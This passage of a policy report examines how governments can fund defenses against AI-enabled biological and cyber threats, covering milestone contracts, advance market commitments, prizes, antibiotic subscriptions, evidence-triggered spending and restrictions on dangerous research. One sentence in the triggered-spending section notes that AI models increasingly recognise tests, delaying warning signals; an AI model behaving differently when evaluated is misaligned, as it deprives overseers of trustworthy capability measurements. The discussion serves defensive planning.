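NIST had its new encryption standards ready early partly because it could run the competition itself. But most defenses depend on companies, and the terms of payment affect whether companies develop them, finish them and keep them available. The evidence is strongest for milestone contracts where the finished product has a likely customer, and for promises to buy products that are nearly ready. Prizes and subscriptions address real problems but have achieved less so far.

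### Milestone contracts

Under a milestone contract, the funder splits a project into stages and pays for each new stage only if the company passed the previous one. This reduces the main cost of push funding, which is paying for failures. Suppose a project has three stages costing $10 million, $30 million and $60 million, and half of the projects that reach each of the first two stages fail there. The funder can expect to spend $40 million per project (10 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.25 × 60), compared with $100 million if it paid for every stage regardless of results.

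NASA used this design from 2006 to get private companies to develop spacecraft that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. One company, Rocketplane Kistler, couldn't raise the private money it had promised, and NASA ended the agreement after paying about $32 million of a possible $207 million. Another, SpaceX, succeeded, and spent about $300 million developing its Falcon 9 rocket. Using its cost model, NASA estimated that developing the rocket by the agency's traditional methods would have cost about $4 billion. But SpaceX could also sell launches to satellite companies, whereas a maker of botulism antitoxin has no such commercial customers.

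The main weakness of milestone contracts is that they assure a company of funding only for the stages they cover. Sandeep Patel, who ran BARDA's venture division from 2020 to 2024, said in Statecraft's *How to Invest Federal Funds Like a VC* that the question he heard most from companies was whether BARDA would have more money for them if they succeeded. Milestone contracts therefore work best when a purchase fund such as BioShield can buy the finished product.

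### Advance market commitments

In an advance market commitment, funders promise to subsidize purchases of any product that meets a published standard, and sellers agree to a maximum price in return. This reduces the hold-up problem because funders commit to a price before companies invest. Funders also don't have to pick a company in advance, whereas the US government did when it picked VaxGen.

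The best-known example began in 2007, when five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, explain the terms, which they had helped design. Companies competed for ten-year contracts to supply poorer countries at no more than $3.50 a dose. Each company also got a share of the $1.5 billion:

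company's share = doses promised per year / 200 million

GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year at first, which earned each company 15% of the fund, or $225 million. The fund paid this as an extra $3.50 per dose, enough for about 64 million of the 300 million doses each company would supply over ten years. Linking the money to promised supply matters because, with a simple subsidy per dose, a company without competitors could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly.

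By 2016 the program was supplying enough pneumococcal vaccine for more than 50 million children a year. Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate that the vaccines have saved 700,000 lives, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how many of those children would have been vaccinated anyway. As a partial check, they compare the program with the rollout of the rotavirus vaccine. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, supported that vaccine over a similar period without a commitment of this kind. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. If pneumococcal coverage had grown at the rotavirus rate, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunized.

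The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières is much more critical. In *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), it points out that 82% of the $1.5 billion went to Pfizer and GSK, and that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000. The obstacle for poorer countries was its price. Shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014 also delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

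Independent evidence supports parts of both accounts. Gavi's final evaluation found that the commitment increased supply and probably coverage, but it found little price competition and no evidence of faster research. It also found it plausible that demand would have been high without the commitment. Gavi's earlier *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* credited several other programs with part of the success. The reviewers in *Unjournal Evals* wanted further checks on the economists' estimates.

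The commitment could have been worthwhile even if it was responsible for only a small part of the faster rollout. Kremer and colleagues calculate that over 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost if the rollout had gone at the rotavirus vaccine's pace. If the commitment caused the whole difference, the subsidy cost about $125 per year of healthy life saved. If it caused a tenth of the difference, the cost rises to $1,250, which is still less than the average annual income in many of the countries. Neither figure includes the regular price of the extra doses.

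The price is harder to judge. MSF thinks the designers could have offered less than $3.50 if the companies had disclosed their costs. Kremer and colleagues reply that a low offer is risky because children go without vaccine if companies refuse the offer. Under one set of assumptions, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 even if there was only a 4% chance that companies would refuse the lower price. But Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both later continued to supply vaccine at $2.90. *Risky business* notes that the companies' costs are still confidential. Overpaying also leaves less money for other vaccines, and pneumococcal vaccines took about 43% of Gavi's vaccine spending from 2016 to 2020, according to *Development strategy and lessons learned for a 10-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccine (PNEUMOSIL®)*.

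Operation Warp Speed is the best evidence that purchase promises can also speed up research. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* (Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim, 2025) puts the program's COVID-19 vaccine orders at $29.2 billion. Under one order, Pfizer would receive about $2 billion for 100 million doses if its vaccine worked. But companies already expected enormous demand, and the vaccines relied on decades of public research. For AI-enabled threats, a purchase commitment is therefore a safer choice for respirators or air disinfection than for a vaccine nobody knows how to make.

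### Prizes

A prize can attract people a funder would not have thought to hire, and the funder pays only for results. In 2014 Britain's Longitude Prize offered £8 million for a quick test to help doctors decide whether a patient needed antibiotics. The prize took ten years to produce a useful product. A Swedish company won it in 2024 with a 45-minute test for urinary infections.

BARDA's SMART Antiviral Prize is for drugs that treat several viruses in the same family. In August 2026, ASPR raised the total prize money from $100 million to $150 million and announced nine winners of the opening round (ASPR, 2026). The winners work on the virus families that include dengue, Zika and chikungunya, and each will receive $2.5 million. The next round offers up to $52.5 million for finding promising compounds and gathering early evidence, which leaves about half the total for later rounds.

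The opening awards pay for further research on a promising idea, so they are closer to grants than to a traditional prize. That helps small teams, which often can't afford years of work on the chance of winning. But even the full $150 million is an eighth of what Pentagon officials say an average countermeasure costs, including failures. The winners will need another funder for large trials, and eventually a buyer. Finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had a similar problem when they built working tools and then struggled to get infrastructure companies to use them.

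### Paying for availability

Some defenses are most valuable when people rarely use them. Doctors hold back new antibiotics so that bacteria don't become resistant, which means a company can develop an excellent drug and sell very little of it. Under Britain's subscription model, the National Health Service (NHS) pays the company a fixed annual fee based on the drug's value, however much of it hospitals use, as NICE's *A new model for evaluating and purchasing antimicrobials in the UK* explains. In return, the company must guarantee supply.

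The NHS signed two pilot contracts for antibiotics in July 2022 and then designed a larger scheme funded at £100 million a year. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m* (2024), each drug will earn between £5 million and £20 million a year. Contracts last three years, and the NHS can extend them by up to 13 more. A drug in the top band could therefore earn £320 million over 16 years.

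NHS England (2024) planned to start the new contracts in April 2026. In June 2026 a health minister said they would start in the first quarter of 2027 (Parallel Parliament, *Antimicrobials*, 2026). According to Marshall's *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027* (2026), a government progress report in December also gave 2027. A subscription can keep a product available for years, but setting one up may take longer than an adaptation buffer lasts.

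The Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025) calls Britain's subscription model "world-leading". But both drugs in the pilot already existed, so it couldn't show whether subscriptions lead companies to develop new ones. The NAO, Britain's public spending auditor, estimates the cost at £1.9 billion over 16 years and wants the government to track the results carefully. Britain's market is too small to pay for a new drug alone, and a drug industry representative has called on other countries to offer similar incentives.

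This design would suit several defenses against AI-enabled attacks. A government could pay a respirator manufacturer to keep spare capacity, or pay the maintainers of important open-source software to fix serious flaws within a set time. The government should occasionally test the service with an unannounced order, because otherwise it may spend years paying for something that fails when needed.

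### Factories in regular use

Paying a subscription to keep a factory available is expensive if the factory has no other work, as the American vaccine centers showed. The alternative is to use a plant that serves ordinary customers and can switch to emergency products. After CSL Seqirus left the centers program, its North Carolina plant kept making seasonal flu vaccine. In 2024 the government hired the company to fill about 4.8 million doses of bird flu vaccine there. The plant had experienced staff and working quality systems because it had made vaccine every year.

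This works best when the emergency product resembles the everyday one, since a flu vaccine plant can't quickly start making antitoxins or respirators. An emergency order may also displace vaccines people need. To widen the range of emergency products that companies could make, IFP has suggested using adaptable technologies against common diseases between emergencies. For example, a company could sell a rapid test for sexually transmitted infections and adapt it when a new pathogen appears.

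### Money that lasts more than a year

A multiyear appropriation reassures companies more than annual budgets do, but Congress can still divert the money, as it did with BioShield. A signed contract with a cancellation fee is harder for a later government to undo. The Pentagon buys some ships and aircraft this way and has usually estimated savings of 5% to 10% compared with annual contracts. Those savings are hard to confirm because the Pentagon didn't also buy the same ships and aircraft under annual contracts.

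The drawback is that the government may end up committed to the wrong product. It could reduce that risk by guaranteeing a company several years of work while keeping the right to change what the company makes.

BARDA has also tried to make money last by setting up an investment fund that combines public and private money and puts any returns into new projects. The aim is to avoid depending entirely on Congress, which may lose interest after an outbreak. Patel acknowledged that the fund needs technologies that can also earn money outside biodefense. It could back a general vaccine technology, but probably not a vaccine for Ebola alone.

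### Spending triggered by evidence

Governments could also agree on funding and contracts in advance and release them only when a warning sign crosses a threshold. This would remove most of the funding stage from the timing test without requiring governments to buy everything immediately. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many such frameworks already work similarly, with the company adding safeguards if a model shows a dangerous ability. A government could tie its spending to the same kind of trigger.

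The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how payout conditions can go wrong. In 2017 the bank sold $320 million of bonds that let it give investors' money to poor countries if an outbreak met set conditions. During the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which killed more than 2,200 people, the bonds paid nothing because too few people had died in a second country. They paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but only in April 2020, after the virus had spread around the world.

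Suppose a government wants the ten million reusable respirators priced earlier at $400 million. It signs a contract that fixes their price and reserves factory capacity for $20 million a year. The order goes ahead automatically if an independent laboratory trial shows that AI at least doubles novices' success at making a harmless virus. If the trial takes three months and delivery takes another nine, the respirators arrive 12 months after the trial begins, compared with 18 if the government had to find the money first.

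Now suppose an early version of the trial gives an unclear warning. The government can order immediately or wait six months for a better trial. If it orders and the warning is false, it has spent $400 million on respirators it didn't need yet. If it waits and the warning is true, workers go without protection for six extra months. The cost of waiting is:

chance of an attack in those six months × harm the respirators would prevent

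The table assumes the respirators would prevent $100 billion of harm in a severe attack, or 10,000 deaths valued at $10 million each. If the warning is true, the government will buy the respirators either way, so their price doesn't affect the comparison.

| Yearly chance of an attack if the warning is true (illustrative) | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of ordering six months late | Order now if the chance that the warning is true exceeds |
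|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $400m | $100m | 80% |
| 2% | $400m | $1,000m | 29% |
| 10% | $400m | $5,000m | 7% |

In the middle row, the government should order the respirators even though the warning is probably false. Officials might hesitate because the public can see a warehouse of unused respirators more easily than a risk the government avoided. Agreeing beforehand on the threshold for ordering makes the decision easier to defend. False alarms also cost less than the table shows if hospitals and fire departments can use some of the respirators.

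Releasing the money in stages would reduce the cost further. The unclear warning might release $40 million for materials and the first million respirators, and confirmation would release the rest.

The choice of signal matters as much as the threshold. An AI company might not want its model to trigger a public alarm, and a respirator manufacturer would benefit from one, so neither should run the test. AI models are also getting better at recognizing tests, which makes a late trigger more likely. A government could set a backup date to review the order even if no test has crossed the threshold.

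An outbreak is a more certain signal, but it comes much later. If cases double every five days, they multiply about a thousandfold in 50 days, long before an order that takes nine months to fill would arrive. An outbreak trigger is therefore better for releasing supplies already in a warehouse, starting vaccine production or paying hospitals.

### Research that could help attackers more

Some research proposed as defense is too dangerous to publish, or to do at all. In 2021 the US Agency for International Development launched a $125 million program to find unknown animal viruses and identify those that might infect people. Supporters hoped it would help scientists prepare vaccines. Critics such as the biologist Kevin Esvelt warned that a public list of likely pandemic viruses would give terrorists instructions long before any vaccine was ready. The agency ended the program in 2023.

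A similar dispute followed experiments published in 2012 that made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets through the air. The researchers argued that health officials could watch for the same mutations in nature. That information is useful, but only if officials detect the mutations and respond quickly, whereas someone with the right skills could copy the method. A laboratory accident could also cause the pandemic the research was meant to prevent.

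A funder can ask who could use a proposal's results first and whether the defense needs the dangerous details. The answers suggest four ways to handle the proposal.

| How to fund it | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Openly | Respirators, air filters, safer programming languages | Knowing how they work helps an attacker very little |
| Openly, after a delay | Details of software flaws | Users need time to install the fix |
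| For vetted people only | DNA sequences that get past screening software | The developers need them to repair the software, but few others do |
| Not at all | Making a dangerous virus more contagious | A defense may take years, but an attacker could use the method much sooner |

The Microsoft-led team that found the weakness in DNA screening software used the third approach. It published its main findings, and a biosecurity nonprofit now decides who can see the most sensitive data.

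Restricting access doesn't remove the danger. The WannaCry attack spread using a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, which had kept the flaw it exploited secret for years. Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking the work, as Schneier complained about Project Glasswing. Funders should therefore review risky proposals before paying for them, using experts who won't receive any of the money. A review at publication comes too late because the dangerous material already exists.

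### Defense or restricted access?

People who agree on this can still disagree about how much to rely on defense. Toner puts adaptation first because she expects dangerous AI capabilities to spread anyway. IFP also criticizes AI safety researchers for giving too little attention to defenses designed for rapid spread, but it wants limits on access where biological defenses are too slow.

The main historical argument for restrictions comes from nuclear weapons, which IFP notes have spread more slowly than most experts expected. However, a nuclear weapon requires uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce and fairly easy to track, while anyone can copy an AI model's files in hours. The comparison is therefore a stronger argument for controls on DNA orders and laboratory equipment than for permanent controls on models.

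Restrictions on models can still give governments more time to prepare. If they lengthened the adaptation buffer in the earlier examples from 12 months to 24, the 18-month respirator program would finish six months early instead of six months late. The national metagenomic network, which takes 30 months, would be six months late, and clean air in the busiest buildings would be 42 months late. The extra year helps only if governments begin the work right away. IFP makes the same point about American export controls on AI chips. It supports the controls but doesn't expect them to preserve the country's lead forever.

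Restrictions and defenses each prevent fewer deaths when the other is already in place. Suppose an unprotected country can expect 100 deaths a year from attacks. If restrictions stop half of the attacks and defenses halve the deaths in the rest, the expected number falls to 25. Either measure alone would prevent 50 deaths, but adding it to the other prevents only 25 more. A government with good restrictions therefore has somewhat less reason to buy expensive defenses, and vice versa. It still has good reason to keep both if it isn't sure that either will work.

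Restrictions can also weaken defense, as Anthropic's cyber safeguards did. Giving vetted users access reduces this problem, but small hospitals and volunteer programmers may not have time to apply.

The best balance probably differs between cybersecurity and biology. Cyber defenders need the same abilities as attackers, so restrictions should be brief, and governments should use that time to get fixes installed. The strongest biological defenses take years, so screening orders for physical materials is worth keeping even after capable models are freely available.

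### Five tests for the current proposals

The record suggests five things to look for in a proposal: a committed buyer, realistic dates, a budget for upkeep, freedom to change targets, and a way to reach organizations that adopt defenses late. The table shows which of these each proposal's published terms include. "Partly" means, for example, that a funder has named likely users without promising to serve them all, or that the tools exist but have no delivery schedule.

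None of the proposals passes all five tests. Unlike BioShield, most can change targets easily, but few have a committed buyer, as BioShield did. The cheapest improvement would be for the British government to say which of the AI Biosecurity Lab's products it would buy, how many, and at what price.

| Proposal | Committed buyer | Realistic dates | Upkeep budget | Freedom to change targets | Route to late adopters |
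|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Other UK biosecurity | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| UK Cyber Shield and NERV Centre | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| UK public-service cyber security | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Foundation resilience grants | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
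| Rosalind Biodefense | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Apollo Program update | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| SMART Antiviral Prize | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
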